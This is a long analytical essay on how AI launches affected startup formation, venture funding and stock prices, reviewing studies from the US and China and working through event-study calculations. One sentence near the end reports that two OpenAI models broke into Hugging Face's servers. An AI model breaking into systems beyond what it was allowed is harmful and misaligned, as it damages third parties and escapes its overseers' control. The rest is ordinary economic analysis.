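To measure exposure, Bena and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, which gives the share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models that concern each of about 19,000 work tasks. They turned these shares into scores for occupations, then averaged the scores in each industry. Software was among the most exposed industries, and mining and delivery services were among the least. The index has the advantage of reflecting what people do with AI, whereas older indices rely on guesses about what it could do. But the conversations took place in December 2024, two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

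Suppose that in 2023 thousands of people founded podcast-editing companies for reasons unrelated to AI, and then used Claude in their work. By December 2024, both the task of podcast editing and its industry would look exposed to AI, and the industry would show a surge of new firms. The surge would have caused the measured exposure, but the regression would make it look as if exposure had caused the surge.

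This problem is probably not severe. Bena and colleagues only sort industries into those above and below the median, so new firms' use of Claude matters only if it moves an industry across the median. Their ranking also resembles those of two older, widely used indices that do not depend on Claude conversations, with rank correlations of 0.7 and 0.8 (1 would mean an identical order). They repeated the analysis with conversations from Microsoft's Copilot and with Claude conversations from August 2025, and the results barely changed. These repetitions address the concern that Claude's users are unusual, but not the timing problem, because they also use conversations from after the launch. Putting one of the older indices into the regression would be a better test.

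A more serious difficulty is that the most exposed industries are software and IT services, and much else happened to software in these years. For example, it recovered from the pandemic differently from restaurants. Bena and colleagues allowed separate trends for industries that lost many firms in 2020 and 2021, and their estimates did not change.

Technology companies also laid off many workers in late 2022 and 2023, and some of those workers may have started firms because they could not find jobs. According to Bena and colleagues, Bao, Lou and Sun study this possibility in the technology sector. (Bao (2025) lists a paper by the same three researchers, still in preparation, on how generative AI affects entry by region and gender.) In their own data, Bena and colleagues found little sign that layoffs pushed people into starting firms. After 2022, founders in exposed industries were more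 likely to come from the fastest-growing employers, and no more likely to come from shrinking ones or to take a pay cut. But Bena and colleagues could match founders' LinkedIn profiles for only about a third of the startups, and founders who could not find a job may be harder to match.

### Small firms, away from the venture capitalists

The extra firms are small. In the Data Axle sample, the whole increase came from firms that began below the median size for their industry. Exposed startups in the Crunchbase database that were founded in 2023 and 2024 began with about one employee fewer than they otherwise would have, compared with an average of 4.6 employees per startup. There were enough new firms to make up for their smaller size, and total employment at firms less than two years old rose by about 7% in exposed industries, though that result is significant only at the weakest of the usual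 levels.

Exposed industries had no extra entry in California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states with the most venture capital, but about 25% more entry in the other states. If investor excitement had caused the rise, companies near the investors should have benefited first. The pattern is more consistent with AI tools letting founders do without a designer or an outside investor. Remote work could also have helped, since it let software founders live anywhere, and the regression doesn't control for it.

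Bena and colleagues used an automated pipeline of language models and search tools to learn from company websites and other public sources how the new companies use AI. Among startups founded in 2023 or later that had enough information online, 43% sold a product that depends on generative AI. Other startups use AI only internally, for coding or marketing. These are harder to count because companies rarely publicize the tools they use internally. The pipeline found verifiable internal use in 13% of the 44,000 startups it could check, which is almost certainly too low. Both new products and cheaper tools seem to have brought in firms, but the data don't show how much of the increase came from each.

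### Twelve million registrations in China

China has a register that covers every company, so a study there does not have to rely on a directory. Cai and colleagues obtained records of 12.8 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024 and placed each one on a map divided into 166,156 hexagonal cells of about 5 square kilometres. They called a cell "high-AI" if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, and 10,183 cells, or 6%, met that test. They reason that people who already know something about AI will be quicker to use new AI tools in a business. The patents were filed years before ChatGPT launched, so the launch could not have influenced which cells counted as high-AI.

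The regression compares high-AI cells with other cells in the same city and quarter. A subsidy that a city gives to all its new firms therefore drops out. After the launch, high-AI cells gained 5.04 more new firms per quarter than the others. The national figure follows by multiplication:

5.04 × 10,183 cells ≈ 51,000 firms per quarter

51,000 × 8 quarters ≈ 410,000 firms

410,000 ÷ 6.87 million registrations after the launch ≈ 6.0%

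The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 5.04 firms per cell runs from 2.3 to 7.8, which implies a national share of about 2.7% to 9.2%. The estimate also depends heavily on a few cells with very large numbers of new firms. When Cai and colleagues capped the most extreme counts, it fell to between 2.5 and 3.7 firms per cell, depending on the method, which would reduce the national share to between 3.0% and 4.4%.

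Multiplying the gap between high-AI and ordinary cells by the number of high-AI cells also assumes that every extra firm in a high-AI cell is new to the country. If the launch persuades five founders to register in a high-AI cell instead of a neighboring ordinary one, the first cell gains five firms and the second loses five, so the gap widens by ten. The calculation would then count ten new firms, although the country gained none. Crowding out causes the same double counting of money in funding studies.

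If about 48,000 founders a quarter had registered in a high-AI cell instead of an ordinary one, the regression would still have produced the 5.04. Ordinary cells in China outnumber high-AI ones by 15 to 1, so each would have lost very little and the loss would be hard to see. There is one reason to doubt that such moves explain most of the effect. Cai and colleagues also compared each high-AI cell with the five nearest cells that had no AI patents, where nearby moves should widen the gap most, and the estimate was slightly smaller, at 4.3. However, the difference is well within the margin of error, and founders can move further than the next cell. The estimates could also be too low, because if ChatGPT led people to start firms in ordinary cells too, the comparison subtracts those firms.

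### Is it the AI talent or the busy street?

High-AI cells are mostly in large cities, in districts where many firms already register. Cai and colleagues measured the effect in numbers of firms, so a busy cell will gain more firms than a quiet one even if both grow by the same percentage. This could matter a lot because, after the launch, monthly registrations of small firms (those with registered capital below 1 million yuan) rose by about 62% nationwide, while registrations of larger firms fell by about 25%.

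If every cell had followed these national rates, a cell that started with about a dozen more small firms and a dozen more large firms per quarter than its neighbours would have gained about 7.7 more small firms than they did and lost about 3.1 more large ones. Cai and colleagues report these same estimates. High-AI cells may not have had such a lead, but it would not be surprising if they did. A regression on percentage changes would help show whether a lead explains the estimates, but the main robustness checks all use counts.

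The placebo tests, which rerun the analysis with labels that should show no effect, address this only in part.

1. Cai and colleagues relabelled cells by their strength in patents unrelated to AI. The estimated effect fell to 0.16 firms, which is indistinguishable from zero, so general inventiveness does not seem to explain the result.

2. They relabelled cells that had more new firms before 2019 than their AI patents would predict. The effect on small firms fell by about 85%, from 7.7 to 1.2.

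3. They assigned the high-AI label at random 100 times. The estimates averaged 0.06, so the original result is very unlikely to be a fluke.

In a January 2026 discussion of *AI as "Co-founder"*, Hui Chen of MIT asked whether AI patents simply mark the places where innovative companies gather. He pointed out that the real test labels the top 6% of cells and wanted the test with non-AI patents to be equally selective. That test labels a quarter of all cells, and the test based on earlier firms labels half. Groups that large inevitably include many quiet cells, where any change would involve fewer firms. The random labels have the same limitation because a random cell is usually quiet.

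Chen also estimated, very roughly, that the shift from large firms to small ones reduced newly registered capital in China by 1.2 trillion yuan a year. The number of new firms can therefore rise while the total capital they register falls. Registered capital is a promise that founders fulfil over several years, so the loss in actual investment is surely smaller.

### A launch in a country without the product

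OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, which makes the country a useful test of how a launch leads to new firms. If the Chinese estimate is right, ordinary access to the product cannot be the main explanation for the new firms there. Cai and colleagues note that some people got around the restrictions with foreign accounts and proxy connections, but this is unlikely to explain hundreds of thousands of registrations, many of them in retail.

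Awareness of ChatGPT is a more plausible explanation. Chinese media covered it heavily, and a founder who read about it could plan an AI business without having used it. Another possible explanation is that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and others launched similar chatbots in response between early 2023 and mid-2024. In that case, ChatGPT would have led to new firms in China mainly by prompting other companies to release products.

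These explanations imply different start dates for the rise in registrations. News can spread in weeks, but domestic tools can help founders only once they are available, and Baidu did not open its Ernie chatbot to the general public until the end of August 2023. Small-firm registrations were already rising at the start of that year. The average cell had about 1.5 new small firms per quarter before the last quarter of 2022 and between 2.5 and 3.2 afterwards. Domestic chatbots therefore cannot explain much of the early rise.

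The increase may not be largely due to ChatGPT either. China began to dismantle its zero-Covid restrictions on 7 December 2022, one week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The city-by-quarter constants account for the effect of reopening on a city as a whole, but not for differences within the city, such as between a shopping district that had been half shut and an industrial estate that had stayed open. Retail had the largest increase of any industry in the study, and entertainment and catering also had clear increases. Cai and colleagues suggest that generative AI helps such customer-facing businesses, but the reopening of a restaurant district would have looked much the same in the data.

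The results by type of firm are easier to connect with AI. A language model scored each firm on whether its business involved developing AI or applying it. Firms that develop AI or its infrastructure account for only about a sixth of the estimated increase, while firms that could apply AI account for about two thirds. This fits the American evidence, but the second group may be broad, since it could include a restaurant that might use a chatbot for bookings.

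### More founders, and more abandoned products

Registers contain little information about what happens after a firm is founded. In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song instead studied about 160,000 product launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new apps and other software. Launches grew by 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. By 2025, launches by solo founders had grown 86% more than launches by teams.

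Teams are an awkward comparison group because they can use AI too. Two friends who would have built one product together might each build one alone, which adds two solo launches and removes one team launch. The 86% is therefore good evidence that the mix of founders changed, but it is not a reliable measure of how many extra products exist.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that much of the growth among solo founders came from "one-shot" ventures, those with no update in their first year. But founders may improve a product without mentioning it on Product Hunt, and the data end in July 2025, less than a year after some of the products launched. The site's rankings are still consistent with the conclusion, as teams' share of the most popular products increased even while the number of solo founders grew rapidly.

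*When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, reaches a more positive conclusion about the quality of new firms. It scores industries by how much AI can help with the tasks of starting a business, using handbooks for entrepreneurs and a survey of 582 founders to build and check the scores. After ChatGPT, industries with higher scores had over 10% more new firms, and those firms were more likely to survive and grew faster. The dissertation shares its title with a 2026 working paper by Marchesi and Tang. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, Marchesi and Tang described their earlier results, which ran only to the third quarter of 2023, as work in progress. Those results already showed more new firms in exposed industries, no change in closures, and more people leaving jobs that AI can help with for self-employment.

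The findings on quality conflict less than they appear to, because launching a product and registering a business require different levels of commitment. Someone can put an app on Product Hunt after a weekend's work, while a registered business has usually taken its founder more work. If AI makes it easier to try an idea, people will try more bad ideas and drop them quickly, and those who go on to build a firm will know more about what customers want. In the dissertation, entry rose most in industries where AI can help and where experimenting matters a lot, which supports this explanation.

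The dissertation found no evidence that AI filled gaps in founders' skills. This doesn't fit well with Cai and colleagues' view that AI can stand in for an experienced co-founder, but their evidence for that view is weak. The share of new firms with a repeat founder fell by only 0.4 percentage points in high-AI cells, from an average of about 27%. The dissertation also found no evidence that the new firms came from a reallocation of capital. Venture investors did spread their money over more startups after ChatGPT, as Gupta and colleagues found, but most of the new firms in these studies never needed venture investors.

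### ChatGPT or generative AI

Not all of this entry should be credited to one launch. In the monthly data, Bena and colleagues start their "after" period in August 2022, when Stable Diffusion was released, and in the yearly data they start it in 2023. Every estimate also covers at least several months after ChatGPT's launch in which better models and cheaper access became available. Most of these regressions would count a company founded in 2024 because of a coding assistant as an effect of "ChatGPT".

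The timing of the increase also suggests that the technology mattered more than the launch. Attention peaked within a few months, but the gap between exposed and other industries in the United States kept widening into 2025, as it would if the tools improved every few months. If the launch had only led people to start firms sooner than they otherwise would have, fewer new firms would have followed later, and there is no sign of that yet.

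Yet access to a capable model was not enough to start the increase. Developers could build on a model much like ChatGPT's for about ten months before the launch, and Bena and colleagues find no rise in new firms in exposed industries during that time. Either the attention ChatGPT drew or its easy chat window seems to have influenced when entry began. Another company's chatbot might have had the same effect a few months later, and annual data would hardly have shown the difference.

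The registers also contain almost no information about new model developers. Of the startups that sell products built on generative AI, only 1.3% develop their own models, infrastructure or data layers, and about 95% depend to a meaningful degree on models from outside suppliers. Nearly all the new firms that researchers have measured are therefore customers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others, any of which could sell the same products itself.

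## Startups that lose from a launch

A launch can hurt a startup by competing with its product, as ChatGPT did with Jasper's, or by drawing its investors towards AI companies. Competition affects only companies with products similar to the new one, but the shift in investment could keep even a dog food company from raising its next round.

### Kill zones and buyouts

Fear of competition can reduce entry before a large company has launched anything. Venture capitalists speak of a "kill zone" around the products of dominant technology firms, where new companies are not worth funding. Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020) tried to explain why one might exist in *Kill Zone*, using a model in which the danger is that a platform such as Facebook will buy the startup.

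In the model, early adopters choose a platform for its technical quality but need time to learn it. If they expect the dominant firm to buy the newcomer, they can wait and get the better technology without switching. Suppose switching costs range evenly from $0 to $100 per person and the new platform is worth $10 a year more than the old one. Early adopters who expect it to stay independent for five years gain $50 by switching, so half switch. If they expect the dominant firm to buy it after one year, they gain only $10, so a tenth switch. Ordinary users follow the early adopters, partly because a platform is more useful when more people are on it. The startup therefore has fewer users and would be worth less on its own. This weakens its position in any sale, so investors have less reason to fund it.

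The standard reply to the kill-zone argument, which Kamepalli and colleagues credit to Phillips and Zhdanov, is that a high price for one startup should encourage people to found others. In 2026, SpaceX announced a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026). Cursor's coding assistant competes with products from the companies that supply its models, so it was well inside any kill zone. The two sides disagree about whether buyers pay enough to reward founders for their work and risk. In the kill-zone model, buyers pay too little because early adopters hold off on using the startup's product.

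Kamepalli and colleagues found that in the three years after Google or Facebook bought a company, venture investment in similar startups fell by over 40% and the number of deals by over 20%. After other software acquisitions, investment rose by over 40%. These results rest on very few purchases (nine, according to Chicago Booth's *How tech giants create kill zones*), and Kamepalli and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

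*Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, by Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, is a much larger test, covering purchases by six technology giants across more than 700 product markets up to 2021. Entry and venture funding fell after the purchases in both the United States and Europe. But the giants may buy into a market when it is at its busiest, so entry might have slowed anyway. The study also measures entry as new firms divided by existing firms, a ratio that falls as a market fills up even if the number of new firms stays the same. Koski and colleagues compared similar markets to limit such problems, but they accept that investors may simply lose interest once the best target has gone. However, among the other studies they review, Prado and Bauer found that venture activity rose for a few quarters after big-tech purchases, and Eisfeld found that the prospect of being bought drew more firms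 into software markets but made them less varied.

A launch is closer to copying a startup than to buying it. Kamepalli and colleagues argue that free copying leaves a new platform with almost no profit, because nobody will switch to it. A law firm might similarly put off buying a startup's contract software if it expects Anthropic to offer the same thing next year. However, an important part of their model is that a platform becomes more useful as it gains users, which is hardly true of contract software. The closest evidence is Wen and Zhu's study of Android app developers, as described by Kamepalli and colleagues. As the threat of competition from Google grew, developers improved the threatened apps less, raised those apps' prices and moved their effort elsewhere. Founders may likewise respond to a launch by building something different, which would leave the number of startups unchanged.

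### Companies priced before ChatGPT

PitchBook estimates that more than 220 private companies once valued at $1 billion or more have fallen below that level, according to The Next Web's *AI is crushing startup valuations for companies that raised before ChatGPT existed*. Companies that last raised money in 2021 are worth 68% less on average, and those that last did so in 2022 are worth 52% less.

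Actual trades point to similar losses. On Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, the median discount to the last funding round is 59.1% for companies that last raised in 2021 and 4.7% for those that last raised in 2025. Capital One bought the financial technology company Brex for $5.2 billion, 58% less than Brex's peak valuation.

ChatGPT's part in these losses is much less clear. Investors set the 2021 prices at the top of a boom, and many of those prices would have fallen whatever OpenAI did. The fallen unicorns include the cosmetics company Glossier and the pet food company The Farmer's Dog, and no chatbot competes with either. Subscription software companies make up 75 of the roughly 220 fallen unicorns, more than any other category, but investors also favoured them in 2021. Without the number of software unicorns at the peak, it is impossible to tell whether they did worse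 than the rest.

Sorting companies by the year of their last round is also misleading. A company that grew quickly after 2021 has probably raised money again and moved into a later group. Many of the companies still in the 2021 group could not raise at a price they would accept. The discount therefore partly reflects which companies struggled, for whatever reason.

The gap between AI companies and others is easier to measure. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (2026) gives these median pre-money valuations for American rounds in the first quarter of 2026.

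| Round | AI companies | Other companies | AI premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $18.7 million | $18.0 million | 4% |
| Series A | $78.0 million | $42.4 million | 84% |
| Series B | $270.8 million | $174.0 million | 56% |
| Series C | $606.5 million | $507.3 million | 20% |
| Series D and later | $4,700 million | $1,285 million | 266% |

The last row mostly reflects a few enormous rounds, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The 84% premium at Series A reflects more typical companies, and it was about 48% in 2025. It widened because AI valuations rose 31%, while other companies' valuations rose 5%, slightly more than inflation. So a non-AI startup that raised a Series A in early 2026 got a somewhat better price than a similar one would have a year earlier. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) puts the non-AI median even higher, at $55 million.

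These medians leave out companies that failed to raise money. Suppose five startups could sell shares at valuations of $20, $30, $40, $50 and $60 million. The median is $40 million. If investors then turn away the two with the lowest valuations, the median rises to $50 million, though no company's valuation has improved. There are some signs that AI companies have better access to funding than others. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) reports that, of the companies that raised their first venture round in 2025, 7.5% of those in AI had raised a second by March 2026, compared with 4.2% of the others. Down rounds, in which a company sells shares at a lower price than before, are rare again, but counts of them also leave out companies that refuse to accept one.

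The Next Web claims that the capital "did not disappear. It moved" from older software companies to AI. If so, funding outside AI should have fallen as AI funding rose. The Venture Monitor's totals and AI shares allow a rough check for the United States:

2025: $321.6 billion × (1 − 0.635) ÷ 4 ≈ $29 billion per quarter outside AI

First quarter of 2026: $267.2 billion × (1 − 0.888) ≈ $30 billion outside AI

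AI funding more than quadrupled in the same comparison, from about $51 billion to $237 billion a quarter. Hardly any of the increase can have been diverted from other startups, unless their funding would otherwise have grown a lot. Crowding out may have been stronger in earlier years, and relabelling complicates the comparison. The claim that particular investors abandoned particular companies for AI still comes from investors and the press, and testing it would require a record of the funding rounds that fell through.

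### The software sell-off of February 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an assistant that can write documents and organise a user's files. On Friday 30 January it released 11 plugins that adapt Cowork to particular jobs. One reviews contracts and sorts non-disclosure agreements (Goodman, *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*). On Tuesday 3 February, shares fell sharply in companies that sell legal information, financial data and advertising. Most of the figures below come from Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

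| Company | Business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Westlaw legal database | about 16% |
| RELX | LexisNexis legal database | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal information | about 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Morningstar | Investment research | 9% |

One software index lost more than $285 billion in value in one day, according to *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff*. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 0.84% that day, so the general market explains little of the loss. Share prices recovered slightly after Anthropic announced partnerships.

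The share price falls are recorded, but traders and analysts inferred that the plugins caused them. That inference is reasonable, since the four companies that fell most all sell legal products or legal information. But the plugins had been public for a full trading day before Tuesday, and the French advertising group Publicis, which fell over 9%, had just published its results. Thomson Reuters shares had also fallen earlier in the year. Reuters reported during Tuesday's trading that they were down nearly 18% on the day and 33% since the start of the year, so they had lost about 18% in 2026 before that day began (0.67 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.82).

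In the first quarter, a fund that tracks software shares fell more than 21%, and Salesforce and ServiceNow each fell more than 30%. PitchBook blames Cowork, though it also lists a war in Iran, higher energy prices and tariff uncertainty among the quarter's shocks. Those other shocks would have hit most of the market, but by 6 February a software index was already down more than 20% for the year while the S&P 500 was flat, according to S&P Global. Most of the decline was therefore specific to software. The price investors paid per dollar of expected sales fell from about $7 to $5.50, also 21%. That suggests they expected roughly the same sales in the coming year but had become less sure that customers would stay after that. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, called the fears "extremely overblown".

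*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a small study, examined trading around another AI event on 24 February. Trading volume roughly doubled for companies that sell services, but it also doubled for the comparison companies, and the service companies' returns were close to zero on average. High trading volume is therefore weak evidence that investors were reacting to a threat to one kind of company.

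A fall in listed share prices can lower startup valuations, because investors expect to sell their stakes for less. If a software company with $100 million in expected sales would now be worth $550 million on the stock market, down from $700 million, a late-stage investor should offer less for its shares. PitchBook reports that the sell-off made it harder for large software startups to go public. Seed investors should care less, because they may not sell for ten years and the market can change several times before then.

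There is no clear evidence that private funding followed share prices down. Early-stage deals in business software had picked up in late 2025, mostly because of new companies built around AI, according to Fortune's *AI is reviving tech sectors that VCs had all but forgotten* (2026). Goodman reported that legal technology still attracted investors after the plugins came out. Investors had negotiated many of the first quarter's rounds before February, so that quarter's figures are weak evidence either way. In the second quarter, the median Series A valuation rose from $62 million to $64 million, but this covers all American startups, including AI companies. A proper test would compare funding over time for startups that sell contract review or similar products with funding for software startups whose products the plugins do not duplicate.

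### Mythos Preview and security startups

Shares in computer security companies fell on 20 February, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Code Security, which finds and fixes weaknesses in software. In May, the investment bank Capstone Partners (2026) reported that private-equity firms had made 23.7% fewer security deals so far that year, and suggested that uncertainty about AI was part of the reason. That explanation is the bank's opinion, and these firms had already been buying fewer security companies the year before.

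In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that became known for its skill at finding security flaws in software. Such a model could hurt security startups by making products that scan code for flaws redundant. It could also help them by frightening companies into spending more on defence.

The data on new security startups come mainly from DataTribe, an investor in the field. Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026) reports that the number of American seed deals in security dipped in the second quarter of 2026. The number dipped again in the third quarter. Over the same two quarters, the share of these deals in AI security rose from just under 25% to more than 33%. Most of the AI security startups protect AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Neither of Help Net Security's accounts attributes the changes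 to Mythos.

The number of AI security seed deals probably increased, because their share rose while the total number of security seed deals fell only slightly. If the total fell from 100 in one quarter to 95 in the next and AI security's share rose from 24% to 34%, AI security would gain about 8 deals and the rest of the field would lose about 13. A larger fall in the total could have raised the share without any additional AI security deals, since 24 deals are 24% of 100 but 33% of 72. Some of the shift may only reflect a change of label. Products for AI agents also appeared in cloud security and application security, so founders can often choose which category to pitch in.

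The shift towards AI also began before Mythos. Companies built around AI made up 50.5% of security venture deals worldwide in 2025, according to PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025). PitchBook's group is broader than DataTribe's because it includes companies that use AI to protect ordinary systems. Total funding for security companies didn't change much when Mythos appeared either. Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Market Review H1 2026* (2026) reports $7.5 billion for the first half of the year. The firm had earlier reported $3.8 billion for the first quarter, which leaves about $3.7 billion for the second quarter.

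Two quarterly declines in a row are common. If the number of deals varied randomly around a constant level, any three consecutive quarters would show two declines one time in six. A decline is even more likely after a strong period, and security seed deals had been recovering before 2026. Security deals had also slumped months before Mythos. *Cybersecurity Venture Capital Activity Declined Sharply in Q3 2025* (Crowdfund Insider, 2025) reports that PitchBook initially counted 158 security deals across all funding stages in the third quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2017. DataTribe acknowledges that the 2026 decline may be ordinary variation.

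Seed deals across all industries, the only available comparison, reached their highest level in about three years in the third quarter. Security did worse, which would be consistent with harm from Mythos. But the all-industry figure includes the AI companies that investors were chasing, so security could have lagged behind it even without Mythos. A better comparison would be another kind of business software that Mythos did not threaten and whose seed deals had risen and fallen with security's before April. Investors had probably agreed to many of the second quarter's deals before Anthropic announced the model. By the third quarter they had other news to react to, such as OpenAI's disclosure in July that two of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

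The prospect of a buyout may also have helped draw founders into agent security, as Phillips and Zhdanov would predict. In July the security company Cyera announced a $1 billion deal for Oasis Security, and two days later Okta said it would buy Permiso. Both buyers wanted technology to secure AI agents, according to Help Net Security.

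## DeepSeek-R1 and what share prices show

The falls in software shares in February 2026 were raw price changes, and a share can fall 10% in a day for reasons unrelated to a launch. Financial economists use event studies to estimate how much of a price change a particular event caused. They have used this method to study the launches of ChatGPT and R1, a model released on 20 January 2025 by DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund.

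On tests of mathematics and science, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models at step-by-step reasoning. Anyone could download R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. R1 cost $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). On Monday 27 January, a week after the release, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost roughly $600 billion in market value that day (Nusca, 2025).

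### Calculating an abnormal return

An event study begins with a period before the event, called the estimation window, in which the researcher measures how a share normally moves with the market. Li, in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI*, uses 120 trading days and stops 20 days before the release, so that early rumours do not distort the result. The usual equation is the market model:

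Rᵢₜ = αᵢ + βᵢ × Rₘₜ + εᵢₜ

Rᵢₜ is the return on share i on day t and Rₘₜ is the return on a market index. The number βᵢ measures how strongly the share responds to the market, αᵢ is its average daily return when the market stands still, and εᵢₜ is whatever the market does not explain. The abnormal return (AR) is the actual return minus the one the model predicts:

ARᵢₜ = Rᵢₜ − (αᵢ + βᵢ × Rₘₜ)

On 27 January the S&P 500 fell 1.5% and Nvidia fell 17.0%. Suppose Nvidia's α is 0.1% and its β is 2, so that it usually moves twice as far as the market.

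Expected return: 0.1% + 2 × (−1.5%) = −2.9%

Abnormal return: −17.0% − (−2.9%) = −14.1%

To judge whether chance could explain this, the researcher compares it with how much the abnormal returns varied in the estimation window. If their standard deviation was 2.5%, the test statistic is −14.1 ÷ 2.5 = −5.6. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this number is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance about one time in 20.

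For an event that takes several days to sink in, the researcher adds up the daily figures to get a cumulative abnormal return (CAR). Random movements add up too, in proportion to the square root of the number of days:

t = CAR ÷ (σ × √n)

where σ is the daily standard deviation and n the number of days. With Nvidia's assumed σ of 2.5%, a CAR has to exceed about 5% to be significant over one day but about 12% over six days. A longer window catches a slow reaction, at the price of more noise and more unrelated news.

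The market model assumes that the event did not move the market, which is false for Nvidia. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth around $50 trillion, so Nvidia's loss took more than one percentage point off the index. Without Nvidia, the index would have fallen only about 0.4%, and Nvidia's abnormal return measured against it would be about −16%.

Studies of many firms average the firms' abnormal returns, which removes much of the noise if the returns are independent. They rarely are when all the firms face the same event on the same day. If 100 firms' abnormal returns each have a standard deviation of 2.5%, their average has a standard deviation of 0.25% when the returns are independent and 1.1% when the correlation between any two is 0.2. A researcher who assumes independence in the second case will report a test statistic more than four times too large.

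### ChatGPT and listed companies

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, asked whether investors expected generative AI to help companies whose staff do work it can speed up. They used an OpenAI model to score 19,265 work tasks. A task counted fully if ChatGPT could already halve the time it takes, and counted half if that would require additional software. Like Gupta and colleagues, they then averaged the scores across each firm's staff, for 2,518 listed American firms. Firms' scores ranged from 27% at the 10th percentile to 44% at the 90th. IBM was among the most exposed large companies, and Starbucks and Walmart were among the least.

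Eisfeldt and colleagues next sorted the firms into fifths by exposure and tracked a hypothetical portfolio that bought the most exposed fifth and bet against the least exposed. From 30 November to 14 December 2022, this portfolio gained about 0.4% a day, or roughly 4.4% over the 11 trading days. Outside that period it gained almost nothing on average. The result was nearly the same when they compared firms only within the same industry, so it does not come simply from technology shares doing well.

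Terada (2025), in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, ran event studies on Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and found that ChatGPT's release had no statistically significant effect on any of them. This doesn't contradict the first result, because a test on one company can miss an effect of this size. If a large technology share's random movements have a standard deviation of 2% a day, the standard deviation over 11 days is 2% × √11 = 6.6%, so a true gain of 4.4% would give a test statistic of 0.7. In a portfolio of several hundred firms, much of the random movement cancels out, although the largest firms still have the most weight. Eisfeldt and colleagues report a test statistic above 3, which implies random movements of only about 0.4% a day.

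The two studies also measure different things. The portfolio would gain if the exposed firms' shares stood still and the unexposed firms' shares fell, whereas Terada tests whether each company's shares moved more than their usual pattern predicts. Terada concludes that OpenAI complements the technology giants more than it competes with them. His stronger evidence is that Microsoft and Apple shares rose significantly when the companies built OpenAI's technology into their own products. The lack of a clear reaction to ChatGPT is weaker evidence because it could also reflect a gain and a loss of similar size. A company like Alphabet, for example, could gain from more productive programmers while losing from a threat to its search engine.

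ChatGPT may not explain all of the 0.4% a day. On 30 November, the first day of the window, the chair of the US Federal Reserve signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and the S&P 500 gained about 3%. The exposed firms tended to be smaller and less profitable, with high share prices relative to their assets, and shares in such firms often respond strongly to interest rates. When Eisfeldt and colleagues adjusted for five common sources of share returns, including company size and profitability, the estimate fell to 0.3% a day. They also chose the window partly because exposed firms' shares were unusually volatile in it, which made a large gain or loss more likely.

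In real estate and leasing, exposed firms lost value compared with less exposed ones, and finance as a whole fell. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest newcomers may displace established firms in some of these industries. A tool that cuts every firm's costs can still reduce an incumbent's profits if it also lets in enough competitors. But exposed firms gained value on average, which implies that investors mostly expected incumbents to keep the savings. This is compatible with Bena and colleagues' finding that more new firms appeared in exposed industries, since most of those firms were too small to hurt a listed company.

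### The week between R1's release and the crash

American markets were closed for a holiday on the day DeepSeek released R1, so share prices there could first react on 21 January. The table uses Nvidia's daily closing prices and the same assumed α and β as before.

| Date (January 2025) | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Expected return | Abnormal return | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | +2.3% | +0.9% | +1.9% | +0.4% | +0.4% |
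| 22 | +4.4% | +0.6% | +1.3% | +3.1% | +3.5% |
| 23 | +0.1% | +0.5% | +1.1% | −1.0% | +2.5% |
| 24 | −3.1% | −0.3% | −0.5% | −2.6% | −0.1% |
| 27 | −17.0% | −1.5% | −2.9% | −14.1% | −14.2% |
| 28 | +8.9% | +0.9% | +1.9% | +7.0% | −7.2% |

The measured change in Nvidia's share price depends on which days are studied. The shares gained 3.5% over the first two trading days after the release, with a test statistic of 1.0, but lost 14.1% on 27 January alone, with a test statistic of −5.6. Over all six days they lost 7.2%, but the test statistic is only −1.2, so chance could explain the loss. The gain on 22 January probably had little to do with R1, because OpenAI and its partners had just announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres.

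The usual rule is to date the event by when the information became public, which favours 20 January. The cost estimate that alarmed investors dates from December 2024, when DeepSeek released R1's underlying model and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. R1 itself did not change between 20 and 27 January, but more people heard of it. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates public attention to R1 from 27 January because DeepSeek's app had by then overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart.

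The week's delay looks like another case in which investors reacted to attention after the capability was already available. Some may also have been waiting for evidence, since outside experts tested R1 and published their findings that week. An investor who waited for those findings would have sold on the same day as one who had only just seen the app.

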